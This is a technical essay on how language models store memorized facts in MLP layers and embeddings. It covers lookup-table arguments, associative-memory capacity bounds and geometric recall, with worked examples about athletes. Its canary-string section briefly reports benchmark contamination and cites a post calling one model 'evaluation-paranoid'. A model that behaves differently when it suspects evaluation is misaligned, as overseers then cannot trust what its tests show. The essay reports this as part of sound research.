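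Entity cells, where they exist, would explain how a model maps several spellings of a name to one identity, but they explain much less about how it then retrieves the facts. A neuron for Michael Jordan could write a distinctive code that later layers still have to match with basketball, Chicago and 1984, much as in the hash-and-lookup account. Yona and colleagues did not trace that part of the computation.

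## Should memorization have interpretable intermediate steps at all?

Nobody found a clean mechanism in Pythia's MLP layers, possibly because none exists. In the fourth of the five posts, Google DeepMind argues that we should expect there to be none. The argument is about the task, so it would apply to any network that has memorized a table of unrelated facts.

### The argument

A task is pure memorization if its answers form a lookup table, so that examples already seen help with new ones only by showing how common each answer is. Google DeepMind illustrates this with two pictures of red and blue points. In one, the positions and colors are random, so the only way to know a point's color is to remember it. In the other, the points form nine clusters in a checkerboard pattern, so anyone can work out a new point's color from its cluster.

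A macrofeature is a property that many examples share, such as "is in the top left cluster". A microfeature, such as "is point number 317", is true of only one example or a few that are nearly the same. In the athlete dataset, "is Michael Jordan" is a microfeature. "Has the first name George" is a macrofeature, but an irrelevant one, because it barely helps predict which sport someone plays. The terms come from an analogy with physics, where a microstate gives the position and velocity of every molecule in a gas and a macrostate gives only properties such as temperature and pressure. A memorization problem is like a question about the gas that you can answer only if you know the microstate.

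The argument then runs as follows:

1. In a pure memorization task, no macrofeature available before the lookup helps to determine the answer.
2. A circuit explanation breaks a computation down into simple operations on intermediate states, and these states have to be macrofeatures that matter to the answer.
3. A network has no need to represent irrelevant macrofeatures, and they wouldn't explain its answers if it did.
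4. So the only complete explanation is the table itself, written out entry by entry.

The opening premise is true by definition, since anyone could use a helpful macrofeature to make better guesses about new names. Thephrase "available before the lookup" excludes features like "plays basketball". Hundreds of athletes share this feature and it answers the question, but the network has it only after the lookup.

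The premise about circuits reflects what interpretability researchers usually look for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines the field as the study of the mechanisms behind generalization. By that definition, pure memorization is at best a marginal topic.

### Every neuron is a lookup table

If a network has a finite set of possible inputs, an exact description of it in terms of microfeatures always exists. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. Google DeepMind points out that we can write the neuron as

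3 × is_LeBron_James + 1 × is_Aaron_Judge + …

with one term for each athlete. For any athlete, exactly one of these microfeatures is 1 and the rest are 0, so the sum always equals the neuron's activation. The layer's output is a weighted sum of these activations, so it has the same form. Each neuron is a lookup table, and training has to find tables that add up to the right answers.

This can work even if no single neuron is interpretable. In the made-up network below, neurons A and C push the answer towards basketball (output weight +1), while B and D push it towards baseball (−1).

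| Athlete | A (+1) | B (−1) | C (+1) | D (−1) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James (basketball) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Michael Jordan (basketball) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Aaron Judge (baseball) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| George Brett (baseball) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The sum is positive for both basketball players and negative for both baseball players, but no threshold on any one neuron separates the two sports. The best description of neuron A is the list of its values for the four players.

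Networks that generalize can also be described with tables. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 70,000 images, so any neuron in a digit classifier can be written as a table with 70,000 entries. But if the neuron responds to vertical edges on the left side of the image, that short description can replace the table, and it also lets us predict how the neuron will respond to a new image. The table is only useful when no better description exists, and according to Google DeepMind, this is always the case in pure memorization.

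The tables might still combine in an orderly way. The network might resemble bagging, a method that adds up many weak classifiers whose errors are unrelated. Each neuron would then be a weak classifier of sports, but their sum would be accurate. The team has no efficient way to search through such hypotheses, though. Whenever an experiment refutes one, a slightly different one can replace it, as happened with hash-and-lookup. It is also unclear how knowing that a lookup resembles bagging would be useful.

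Google DeepMind also suggests asking why a model gives an answer, instead of how. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to an output. They would reveal little about a network trained directly on a table, because the responsible entry is already known. They might reveal more about a language model, which picks up facts as a by-product of learning to predict text.

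### How long does an explanation have to be?

The team also argues from description length, the number of bits in the shortest complete description of something. If each of N entities has one of K equally likely answers, chosen at random, then recording all the answers takes at least N log₂ K bits on average. For 1,500 athletes and three equally common sports, this is 1,500 × 1.585, or about 2,400 bits, not counting the list of names. An explanation that lets a reader predict every athlete's sport has to contain those bits in some form. In contrast, addition modulo 97, which keeps only the remainder after division by 97, has a table of 9,409 entries, but its rule fits on one line.

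But a long explanation can still be readable. A telephone directory is long and clear, and a network with one neuron per athlete would be too. The team accepts this but is still pessimistic, because one neuron per entity is very inefficient, and training is a giant exercise in curve fitting that probably has many dense, unreadable solutions. With an algorithmic task, the structure of the problem can push training towards a solution that people can follow. A readable solution may also exist for a table of facts, but there is no strong reason to expect training to find it.

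The team also trained toy models, MLPs with one or two layers, to map pairs of integers to random binary labels. This avoided two problems of the athlete study, because the labels had no hidden pattern and the team could generate as much data as it liked. The toy models were no easier to interpret, and the team found no internal sparsity or meaningful intermediate states in them.

However, the team never published these experiments in detail. The introduction to the series says that the fourth post studies the toy models, but the post contains no results from them. Lawrence Chan, who had worked with Nanda on an earlier interpretability paper, asked about this in a comment. The team told him privately that they had run several toy experiments and left them out because the results were all negative. Nobody else can check how large the networks were or which methods the team tried, so we can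 conclude little from the toy models except that experienced researchers looked and found nothing.

### "Is Michael Jordan" is a readable step

The argument doesn't rule out a network that first recognizes Michael Jordan and then produces facts about him. "Is Michael Jordan" may be a microfeature, but anyone can understand it. The Jordan unit in the four-name example is an interpretable intermediate step of this kind, and the entity cells that Yona and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B may be others.

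The argument therefore rules out interpretable features shared by a group of entities, but still allows features for individual entities. A network that has memorized a random table should have no interpretable feature that covers Jordan and forty other players, unless that feature is their sport or an irrelevant property such as a shared first name.

Whether something is a microfeature also depends on what counts as an example. The athlete dataset has one entry for Michael Jordan, but a language model's training text mentions him in many places, and recognizing him helps to predict the words "Bulls", "1984" and "Space Jam". Chan calls "Michael Jordan" a macrofeature for this reason, and expects a wide enough SAE would find it. So representing a famous person as a unit helps a language model predict text, but using a single neuron for this has no added benefit.

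Even so, an entity feature explains only part of the lookup, because no general rule links each player to his sport.

### Facts with rules of thumb

Few real facts require pure memorization. Google DeepMind describes many of them as "memorisation with rules of thumb", where earlier examples help somewhat but getting every case right still requires memory. For example, adding "s" usually forms an English plural, but a learner has to memorize "children".

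Facts about the same thing can also help predict each other. Suppose a thousand points are each randomly colored blue or red, and 95% of the blue points are circles and 95% of the red points are crosses. Storing the colors and shapes separately takes 2 bits per point. Storing the colors and then only the exceptions takes about 1.29 bits, so representing the correlation would help a network with limited space. The facts about Michael Jordan are correlated in much the same way.

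The probes on Pythia showed that even athletes' names contain some information about their sport, perhaps partly because of the names' cultural origins. The Google DeepMind team left these clues aside because they are far too weak to explain the model's accuracy. The team accepts that it makes sense to look for macrofeatures inside the network for facts like these, and applies its argument only to the part that rules of thumb don't explain.

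It can also be hard to tell whether a table has a rule. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a small transformer on division modulo 97. To someone who doesn't know the rule, the data look like arbitrary labels on pairs of integers, much like the toy models' data. The network got 99% of its training pairs right in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on other pairs stayed near 0% for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99% only after about 79,000. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Anyone who had tested the network at step 20,000 would have concluded that it had memorized a table without a pattern.

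The pattern may also be one that nobody would think to look for. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that solved modular addition using Fourier transforms, a strategy researchers understood only in retrospect. The team could be sure that no helpful macrofeature existed when the labels were random, but failing to find one for real facts is weaker evidence that none exists.

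### Can memorized answers depend on irrelevant steps?

A comment on the study raised a different objection. Base64 encodes data as ordinary characters, and "VA==" is its encoding of the letter T. A person learning base64 might memorize this pair indirectly, by noticing that "VA" and "T" together make "VAT" and then thinking of value added tax whenever they see "VA==" to recall the T. The commenter suggested that language models may also learn some facts this way, by amplifying coincidences among things they have already learned.

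This mnemonic doesn't help with any other base64 code, so the task is still pure memorization. Yet the lookup would go through a readable intermediate step, "value added tax". If models do this, a step can be readable and essential without being a macrofeature that helps with the answer. The commenter offered no experiment, and such links would be hard to find in a large model because each would depend on a different coincidence.

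There is some evidence that memorized answers can depend on intermediate steps that don't determine them. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, but replaced 5% of the sums in the training data with random wrong ones. The transformers could reproduce these wrong sums only by memorizing them, which they eventually did almost perfectly while still adding correctly on new problems.

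The network still computed the correct sums, which it would not need to do if it stored the wrong ones in a separate table. Du and colleagues read off the first digit of the answer using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer. At layer 2, this gave the correct digit for about half of the corrupted problems and the memorized digit for about 10%. At layer 3, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

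One neuron shows how the switch can happen. Early in training, it was active whenever the sum lay between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. The network later memorized 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, which is actually 7564. The neuron kept its general pattern, but its activation on this problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18. One could describe this as addition with an exception, where the addition is interpretable and the exception is a microfeature.

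In a second task, the networks answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers to memorize. When Du and colleagues removed information about the mentor from the activations, the network got substantially worse at reproducing the memorized wrong answers, even though a network could memorize them without identifying Adam's mentor, Drew. The effect was milder than on correct answers.

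These results are evidence against the idea that a network leaves out steps it doesn't need. But the networks had only four and eight layers, and 95% of their training problems followed the rule of addition. Learning addition helped with those problems, and the networks could reuse it for the memorized sums. A table that is random throughout has no rule to learn, so a network memorizing it would have no similar computation to reuse.

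### Canary strings

Chan's comment also gives what may be the best example of pure memorization in real language models, the canary string. This is a unique string of hexadecimal digits that researchers put in benchmark files so that AI developers can recognize the files and keep them out of training data. The practice began with BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, and the string then spread to other benchmarks and to blog posts about them.

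The filtering has not always worked. The blog post *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced canary strings. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 Pro could reliably output the BIG-bench string.

The BIG-bench canary string contains 32 random hexadecimal digits. Each digit carries 4 bits, for a total of 128 bits that no heuristic can reduce. A model can't draw on related facts to produce the digits, as it can for Michael Jordan's team and league. A feature for "this is the BIG-bench canary" would be interpretable, but it wouldn't explain the digits themselves. Chan wasn't sure how an SAE would handle a one-off case like this.

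The parts of memorization that aren't specific to one string may be easier to understand. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) suggests that memorized text might depend on a "trigger" circuit, which controls when the model uses that text, and on storage spread through the model. The paper found evidence for the trigger, but it takes the idea of spread-out storage from other work and presents the combination only as a hypothesis.

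Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, continued training Pythia models on text with new passages inserted, some with their tokens shuffled. The models generally memorized shorter stretches of the shuffled passages than of the unshuffled ones, which suggests that knowing ordinary language helps them memorize. But better-trained models memorized longer stretches of the shuffled passages too. Huang and colleagues suggest that models may have a general mechanism for storing arbitrary text, perhaps learned from web addresses and random identifiers. Researchers could in principle understand such a mechanism without being able to explain any particular digit it stores, just as a programmer can understand a hash table without knowing what is in it.

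### Structure without a reason

The argument also assumes that a network develops useful internal structure only if the task encourages it, but some networks develop structure anyway. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that when a network learned random labels for images, its first-layer weights still lined up with the main directions in which the images vary. This structure reflects the images and doesn't explain how the network finds the labels.

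Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) provide a stronger case in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They trained transformers and other networks to memorize the connections in a graph, such as one with many separate paths leading out from a central point. In each training example, the network received one point and had to predict a neighbor. Nobody could infer a missing connection from the others, so each was an isolated fact.

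A network could store such facts as a plain lookup table. Give each point u a vector Φ(u) at right angles to all the others, and score a possible connection from u to v as

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

where the matrix W is the sum of Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ over all the connections. The score is high for connected pairs and zero for the rest, and the vectors themselves contain no information about the graph. But the networks learned something else. Their vectors for the two ends of a path were more similar than vectors from different paths, although the two ends never appeared together in training. The networks had arranged the points in a kind of map.

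Noroozizadeh and colleagues ruled out the obvious reasons for this. The networks could store a plain table, because they learned one when the researchers fixed the vectors in advance. The table was also easier to find. On small graphs, it formed after two training steps, while the map took about 100. The map wasn't much more compact either, since the table was at most twice as complex for these sparse graphs. The researchers can partly explain the result for a very simple two-layer network, but not for deeper ones.

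An argument like Google DeepMind's, that the facts were unrelated and nothing in the task favored anything but a table, would therefore have led a researcher to the wrong conclusion at the start of this experiment. The way a network is trained can also matter. Sheppard and colleagues trained two networks to draw the same butterfly, one of them with an added penalty for irregular activations. The pictures were nearly identical, but the units of the penalized network followed the butterfly's symmetry much more closely.

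The graph result has limited scope. It comes from artificial graphs, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that a plain lookup is enough to explain how transformers store disjoint facts, which have no entities in common. Canary strings are disjoint in this sense, and the link from an athlete's name to a first fact about him nearly is. For these, the argument gives good reason to expect no readable groups between input and answer. But most of what a model stores about Michael Jordan also involves teammates, teams and cities that appear in many other facts, much as the points of a graph appear in several connections. A model could organize those facts in a readable way even if a plain table would have worked just as well.

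## How can an MLP store more facts than it has neurons?

A table of facts uses some of a network's capacity even if the table has no interpretable structure. Pythia 2.8B probably stores more facts than there are neurons in the five MLP layers that look up athletes' sports. An associative memory could store this many by spreading each fact across all of a layer's neurons. According to a rival account, geometric recall, the network stores the facts in the vectors that represent entities instead of in the MLP.

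### The cost of one neuron per fact

In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues described MLP layers as key-value memories. In the simplest version, a neuron's input weights are the key, and its output weights are the value it adds when the incoming vector matches the key. The Jordan unit in the four-name example works this way. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that early interpretability work assumed individual neurons store facts, and that storing them this way uses far more parameters than necessary.

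In a layer with 10,000 neurons and a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, each neuron has 1,000 input weights and 1,000 output weights. If each neuron stores one fact, the layer uses 2,000 weights per fact. But picking one answer out of 1,024 takes only 10 bits. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a finding by Allen-Zhu and Li that trained language models store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, five weights would be enough for one fact, and the layer could hold 4 million facts.

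The earlier description-length argument also sets a counting limit on storage. A network with W parameters of b bits each can record any choice of one of V answers for each of F entities only if

bW ≥ F log₂ V

If there are F facts and as many possible answers, the number of parameters has to grow at least as fast as F log F, so W parameters can hold at most W / log W facts, up to a constant factor. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, by Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, reports that several studies found trained language models storing facts at this optimal rate.

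MLPs that assign neurons to individual facts or entities usually also keep their vectors at right angles, which also requires a large network. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) built an MLP of this kind with three neurons for every possible pair of subject and answer, so 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers require 3 million neurons. They chose this design because it is easy to analyze, and they note that the network could be much smaller if the vectors were not quite at right angles.

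### Storing facts on top of each other

An associative memory is a single matrix that holds many facts at once. Each fact has a key vector k (for the entity) and a value vector v (for the answer). The matrix is the sum of their outer products:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_F k_Fᵀ

The entry in row a and column b of the outer product vkᵀ is the a-th number in v times the b-th number in k, so the matrix strengthens the connections between inputs and outputs that are large together. Researchers call such memories Hebbian, after the neuroscientist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections between brain cells strengthen in a similar way.

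To look up fact j, the network multiplies the matrix by its key:

W k_j = (k_j·k_j) v_j + sum over all other facts i of (k_i·k_j) v_i

The first term is the signal, and the rest is cross-talk, the unwanted contribution of the other facts. If all the keys are at right angles to each other, there is no cross-talk, but a space with d dimensions can hold only d such keys.

Three keys in two dimensions show what happens beyond this limit. Suppose the key is (1, 0) for a baseball player, (0, 1) for a football player, and (0.6, 0.8) for a basketball player. All three keys have length 1. The value vectors for the three sports are at right angles, so the score for each sport is the dot product of the query with that player's key. The numbers after the arrows are the squares of these dot products.

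| Query | Baseball | Football | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball player (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 → 0.36 |
| Football player (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 → 0.64 |
| Basketball player (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 → 0.36 | 0.8 → 0.64 | 1 |

The correct sport has the highest score in every row even without squaring, but its lead over a wrong answer is sometimes only 0.2. The smallest such lead is the memory's margin. Squaring leaves the signal at 1 and shrinks the cross-talk from 0.6 to 0.36 and from 0.8 to 0.64, so the margin rises to 0.36. Higher powers would increase it further.

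The memory has more trouble when entities share an answer. Suppose the football player plays baseball instead. For the basketball player's code, baseball now scores 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and basketball only 1. No other linear map could fix this, because the basketball player's code is 0.6 times the first player's code plus 0.8 times the second's. Any linear map that scores baseball above basketball for the first two players must do the same for the third. Squaring 0.6 and 0.8 before adding them makes the two sports tie at 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Cubing them lowers baseball's score to 0.728 while basketball stays at 1, so the memory gives the right answer.

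Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a linear memory can hold many facts, but only if every key has a different answer. Without this condition, its capacity may fall to d. This limits storage of facts such as athletes' sports, where 1,500 names share three answers.

### How neurons multiply

A linear memory also can't combine the tokens of a name. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, note that it has to map the sum of two vectors to the sum of their outputs, so it can't give the combination an output of its own. This is the obstacle from the four-name example, and squaring removes it. Let the vectors m, t, j and d for Michael, Tim, Jordan and Duncan have length 1 and be at right angles to each other, and consider a neuron that computes

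((m + j − t − d)·x)²

For Michael Jordan, x = m + j, so the neuron outputs 2² = 4. For Tim Duncan, it outputs (−2)² = 4. For the crossed names, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, one token adds 1 and the other subtracts 1, so the output is 0. This one squaring neuron therefore separates the players from the crossed names, which a single ReLU unit can't do.

Gated MLP layers multiply two numbers in each neuron. Garcia and colleagues write such a layer as

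MLP(x) = B((Ax) ⊙ σ(Gx))

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In the version they analyze, σ leaves its input unchanged, so each neuron outputs the product of two linear scores.

Products like these turn a squared memory back into a linear one with more dimensions. In two dimensions, let φ(x) = (x₁², √2 x₁x₂, x₂²). Then φ(x)·φ(z) = (x·z)², so an ordinary associative memory that uses φ(k) as its keys gives exactly the squared scores in the table. The function (x·z)² is an example of a kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs through features like these. The input half of the MLP computes the features, and the output matrix B stores the facts.

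### How many facts fit?

Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. In d dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 1/√d in size, or 0.03 when d is 1,000. This small overlap allows a linear memory to hold far more than d facts. When the network looks up one fact, each of the others changes a wrong answer's score by the overlap of two keys times the overlap of two values, or roughly 1/√d × 1/√d = 1/d. These contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so F of them add up to about √F/d. The correct answer's score is about 1, so the memory works until F approaches d².

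Nichani and colleagues prove that a matrix with d² weights can store d² facts, up to logarithmic factors, provided that the facts' keys and values point in random directions and no two facts share an answer. They also trained linear memories of different sizes, and the number of facts each could recall with at least 99% accuracy grew as the theory predicts. Training finds such a matrix easily, since one step of gradient descent on a simple loss produces the sum of outer products. Bietti and colleagues show that ordinary training with fixed embeddings leads to a weighted version of this sum.

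Nichani and colleagues prove that an MLP with m neurons can store about md facts, again up to logarithmic factors. In their construction, the input weights are random. Each neuron's output weights are a weighted sum of the answers to all the facts, so every neuron stores a little of every fact. Each answer's weight depends on how strongly the neuron's input weights match that entity's key. The sum of the neurons' contributions is close to the output of a memory that raises similarities to some power.

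When each fact has a subject and a relation, such as a person and "plays the sport of", the construction also needs roughly as many neurons as there are facts with the same answer. For 1,500 athletes and three sports, this is only about 500 neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Attention weights can also store the facts instead of the MLP, so a high storage rate for a whole model doesn't show where its facts are stored.

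Garcia and colleagues removed most of the remaining inefficiency. Their simplest construction fills A and G with random numbers and makes B the sum of outer products of the answers with the resulting features. For keys and values in random directions, the margin is at least

1 − C √(F log F / (md))

where C is a constant. The 1 is the signal, and the rest is a bound on the cross-talk. A rough calculation explains the formula. With m random neurons, the layer only approximates the squared similarity, with an error of about 1/√m for each pair of keys. Multiplying by the overlap of two values, 1/√d, and adding up F terms with random signs gives √(F/(md)). The factor log F allows for the worst case among all the facts and wrong answers.

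The margin is positive once md is larger than C² F log F. The layer has 3md weights, so it needs a number of weights proportional to F log F to store F facts. A layer with W weights therefore stores a number of facts proportional to W / log W. This matches the counting limit up to a constant factor, with an extra logarithmic factor if one counts bits instead of weights.

To compare methods, Garcia and colleagues searched for the narrowest MLP that could store a random one-to-one table of up to 16,384 facts without error. The method of Nichani and colleagues needed about 10 to 104 times as many parameters as Garcia and colleagues' best version. That version adjusts the input weights to the facts by least squares, so it isn't fully random. It still needed about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent.

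One trained network stores a table of 16,384 books and their authors in a gated MLP with only 512 neurons, or 32 facts per neuron. Each vector has 256 dimensions, so the layer has 3 × 512 × 256 weights, or 24 per fact. Using one neuron per fact would take 768 weights per fact. An MLP with constructed rather than trained weights did nearly as well with 1,024 neurons.

### What happens with less convenient vectors?

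Because vectors inside language models don't point in random directions, Garcia and colleagues extend the margin bound to arbitrary vectors. The extended bound includes penalties that increase the cross-talk when keys resemble each other, when values resemble each other, or when entities with similar keys also have easily confused answers.

Hashing is useful because similar keys reduce the number of facts a memory can store. The names Michael Jordan and Michael Smith initially have similar vectors because they share a token, and a memory that used these vectors as keys would mix up their facts. Earlier layers that make the vectors less similar, as Pythia's MLP layers do, would let the memory store more facts.

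The constructions also work with vectors from a real language model. Garcia and colleagues recorded inputs and outputs of the middle MLP layer of Qwen3-0.6B on Wikipedia text and used them as keys and values. The width their construction needed still grew as expected for tables of 512 to 16,384 entries. However, the test doesn't show that Qwen's own layer works this way.

In a transformer, an MLP rarely receives exactly the stored key, because attention mixes in information from other tokens. When Garcia and colleagues placed trained fact-storing MLPs after an attention layer, the complete model made errors even when the MLP alone recalled every fact. These errors disappeared only when the margin was well above zero. The more irrelevant tokens the text contained, the further the MLP's input was from the stored key.

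They also had to change the transformer to make sure it stored the facts in the MLP. They removed the connection that carries information past the attention layer and froze some of the attention weights. In a looser test that let the attention layer learn particular facts, the transformer stored 2 to 8 times as many facts with the same number of MLP parameters, which suggests that attention had stored some of them.

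### Is every MLP an associative memory?

Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP is exactly equal to a kernel memory of its own examples, after a step called whitening. Whitening rescales the features so that, over the stored examples, they have equal strength and no correlation with each other. If φ(x) is the vector of neuron activations, the MLP's output is Bφ(x). Let S be the average of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ over F examples, and let yᵢ be the MLP's output on example i. If S has an inverse, then for every input z,

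MLP(z) = (1/F) × sum over i of yᵢ K(xᵢ, z), where K(x, z) = φ(x)ᵀ S⁻¹ φ(z)

The proof is short. Since yᵢ = Bφ(xᵢ), the average of yᵢφ(xᵢ)ᵀ is BS. Multiplying by S⁻¹φ(z) gives Bφ(z), which is the MLP's output.

Whitening is also a practical way to reduce cross-talk. In the example with two baseball players and one basketball player, squaring led to a tie. The three features x₁², √2 x₁x₂ and x₂² are enough to tell three keys apart, so whitening removes the cross-talk completely. The basketball score becomes x₁x₂ / 0.48, which is 0 for the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 1 for (0.6, 0.8). With more facts than features, some cross-talk remains.

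But the theorem gives little evidence about how a trained model recalls facts. It holds for any MLP, including one with random weights that has memorized nothing, because the "stored" outputs are whatever the MLP produces. It also holds for any set of examples varied enough for S to have an inverse, which takes at least as many examples as neurons. The 1,500 athletes would be too few for a Pythia layer with about 10,000 neurons. The theorem therefore provides a way to rewrite the layer as a sum of facts, but training may not have built it that way.

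Storage capacity doesn't identify the mechanism either. Dugan and colleagues describe an earlier construction from the same group that works differently. It first turns each key into a short code with about log F dimensions, then uses a linear decoder to expand the code into the answer. This construction also reaches the optimal rate, so a language model that stores facts at that rate could be using either method or neither.

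The constructions show that a network can store facts almost as compactly as possible using dense, random-looking weights and no neurons that a person could label. Garcia and colleagues analyze MLPs they built themselves, in one-layer transformers, and leave trained language models to future work. Training produced networks 6 to 10 times smaller than their best construction, so those networks may store facts by a different method.

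### Facts in the embeddings

Geometric recall is possible because an entity's vector can contain its attributes. Nichani and colleagues and Bietti and colleagues assumed fixed random embeddings, so the facts had to be stored in other weights. Ravfogel and colleagues trained the embeddings too. Their small transformers stored the facts in the embeddings, and the MLP only selected the requested attribute.

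A one-layer transformer can provably answer every question about N subjects and R relations correctly when each relation is a random one-to-one mapping and all relations share the same N possible answers. An embedding dimension of 6R log₂ N + 1 and an MLP width proportional to R log N are enough. The MLP in the proof has three layers instead of the usual two.

In the construction, each answer has a code of 6 log₂ N numbers, all either +1 or −1. A subject's embedding is a stack of R such codes, one for each relation, followed by a zero. The embedding for relation number r is all zeros except for the number r at the end. Attention adds the two embeddings. The MLP then computes a gate for each block ℓ,

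g_ℓ = 2|r − ℓ|

which is 0 for the requested relation and at least 2 for all others. For each number c in block ℓ, it outputs

ReLU(c − g_ℓ) − ReLU(−c − g_ℓ)

If the gate is 0, this equals c. If the gate is 2 or more, both terms are zero, because c is always +1 or −1.

Suppose Michael Jordan's embedding contains shortened codes for "basketball" (+1, −1) and "Chicago" (+1, +1), and the question is about relation 1, his sport. The gate is 0 for the first block, so the MLP lets (+1, −1) through, and 2 for the second, so it blocks "Chicago". The same MLP works for any other player, because nothing in its weights is specific to Jordan.

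The counting limit still applies to this method. The MLP is small because N embeddings, with R codes each, hold the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of parameters is similar, but looking up an embedding takes less computation than running a large MLP. They also give a version without an MLP, in which attention heads do the selecting.

### Do trained networks learn the selector?

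Ravfogel and colleagues tested this with 4,096 subjects and 2 to 16 relations. The trained networks used an ordinary two-layer MLP. With learned embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough to memorize all the facts, but 16 relations required at least 512 dimensions when the embeddings were random and frozen.

The difference grew with the number of subjects, N. For eight relations and up to 32,768 subjects, the dimension needed with learned embeddings grew with log N. With frozen embeddings, it grew roughly in proportion to N when the MLP had 64 neurons, and with √N when the MLP's width was four times the dimension. Both frozen-embedding results match a capacity of about md facts, so those networks behaved like associative memories.

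The researchers then fitted one linear map per relation from a subject's embedding to its answer. On held-out subjects, these maps recovered the answers almost perfectly in all networks with enough capacity. With frozen embeddings, the maps did no better than chance.

To test whether the MLP uses this information, the researchers changed a subject's vector just enough to replace one answer with another. They scored each network on whether its output followed the change for that relation and whether its answers for the other relations stayed the same. Both usually happened. The scores are somewhat optimistic because they tried several versions of the change for each setting and reported the best.

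The most direct test is the earlier freeze-and-swap experiment. The researchers froze the trained network and used the linear maps to calculate subject embeddings that contained new random answers. An MLP that had stored the old facts should fail on these embeddings, but the networks reached accuracy that Ravfogel and colleagues describe as substantial. The same procedure gave near-chance accuracy when the original network had frozen embeddings.

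The two kinds of network also make different errors. With 16 relations and 48 dimensions, the networks with learned embeddings answered 59% of questions correctly. In 84% of their errors, they gave another attribute of the same subject, which is like answering "Chicago" when asked for Jordan's sport. Random errors would do this 0.37% of the time. In frozen networks with similar accuracy, the share was 39%. Nobody has run this comparison on a large language model.

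Questions with several steps are harder for this method. To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" in a single pass, the embedding of x would need to contain the answers to all two-step questions about x. With 16 relations, there are 256 two-step questions and 65,536 four-step questions. Otherwise, the MLP must become a lookup table with a width proportional to the number of facts. Ravfogel and colleagues show that writing out the intermediate answers avoids the problem, because the model can then look up each new entity's embedding.

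### What should researchers expect to find inside an MLP?

The two accounts lead to different expectations about an MLP that helps to recall facts:

| | Associative memory | Geometric recall |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the facts | All over the MLP's weights | The vectors for entities |
| What a neuron responds to | An arbitrary mix of entities | The relation in the question and part of an answer's code |
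| Effect of switching off one neuron | Small changes to many unrelated facts | Damage to one relation, for all entities |
| Typical error | An answer that belongs to another entity | Another attribute of the same entity |
| Readable features | At best one for each entity | One for each relation, which also works for new entities |

A person could still describe an associative memory entity by entity, but a transcoder would need a very large number of latents to copy it in that form. A selector would be much easier to copy because it has only a few operations, which apply to every entity.

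The early MLP layers in Pythia can't be selectors of this kind, because they made an athlete's sport available even when the prompt contained only the name and so gave no relation to select. An associative memory could also explain why different neurons mattered for different facts about Michael Jordan. Each neuron's output weights would contain so many other answers that its effect on "basketball" would be only weakly related to its effect on "1984". But a single-layer memory doesn't explain why the five layers depended on each other. Purely random features also wouldn't produce the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B or a neuron as closely tied to one sport as the baseball neuron.

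Selection is more plausible in later layers. Liu and colleagues found that relation-specific neurons in Llama-2 were mainly in the middle layers and also mattered for new entities. Selection could explain both findings.

Ravfogel and colleagues found that linear probes on the entity vectors of five pretrained language models could often predict the first token of an attribute. For people, the average score across the models rose from 0.44 at the input embeddings to 0.69 at the best layer, where 1 means the correct token always ranks first. The best layer was usually in the second half of the network. But these results are correlational and compatible with both accounts, because an associative memory in the early layers could have written the attributes into the vector, as seems to happen in Pythia.

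Geometric recall suits entities that have their own embedding and take part in many relations. For example, "France" is often a single token, and training can store its capital, language and currency in that token's vector. But this may have limits, because a large model uses the same embedding for many purposes. Nichani and colleagues assumed fixed embeddings because a memory that handles one subtask can't adjust shared embeddings to suit that subtask.

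Linear probes recover fewer answers when entity names span several tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small language model on roughly 184,000 sentences about real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. When every word was a separate token, linear probes recovered 71% of the answers from the embeddings. In a similar experiment with a single token for each entity, they recovered over 97%.

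For a name like Michael Jordan, a model may need both methods. Early MLP layers could use an associative memory to turn the two tokens into a vector that contains his attributes, and later layers could select the attribute needed to answer the question. Isolated facts, such as the digits of a canary string, have no other relations to share a vector with, so an associative memory suits them better.

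## What would a transcoder need in order to represent a lookup table?

An MLP layer can store a lookup table in dense weights with no readable parts. To represent that table, a transcoder only has to produce the same outputs using a few latents at a time, without copying the weights. For a table of names, it could use one latent per entity or one per attribute. It could also use latents for parts of names and for common groups, and leave the rest of the output in the error term.

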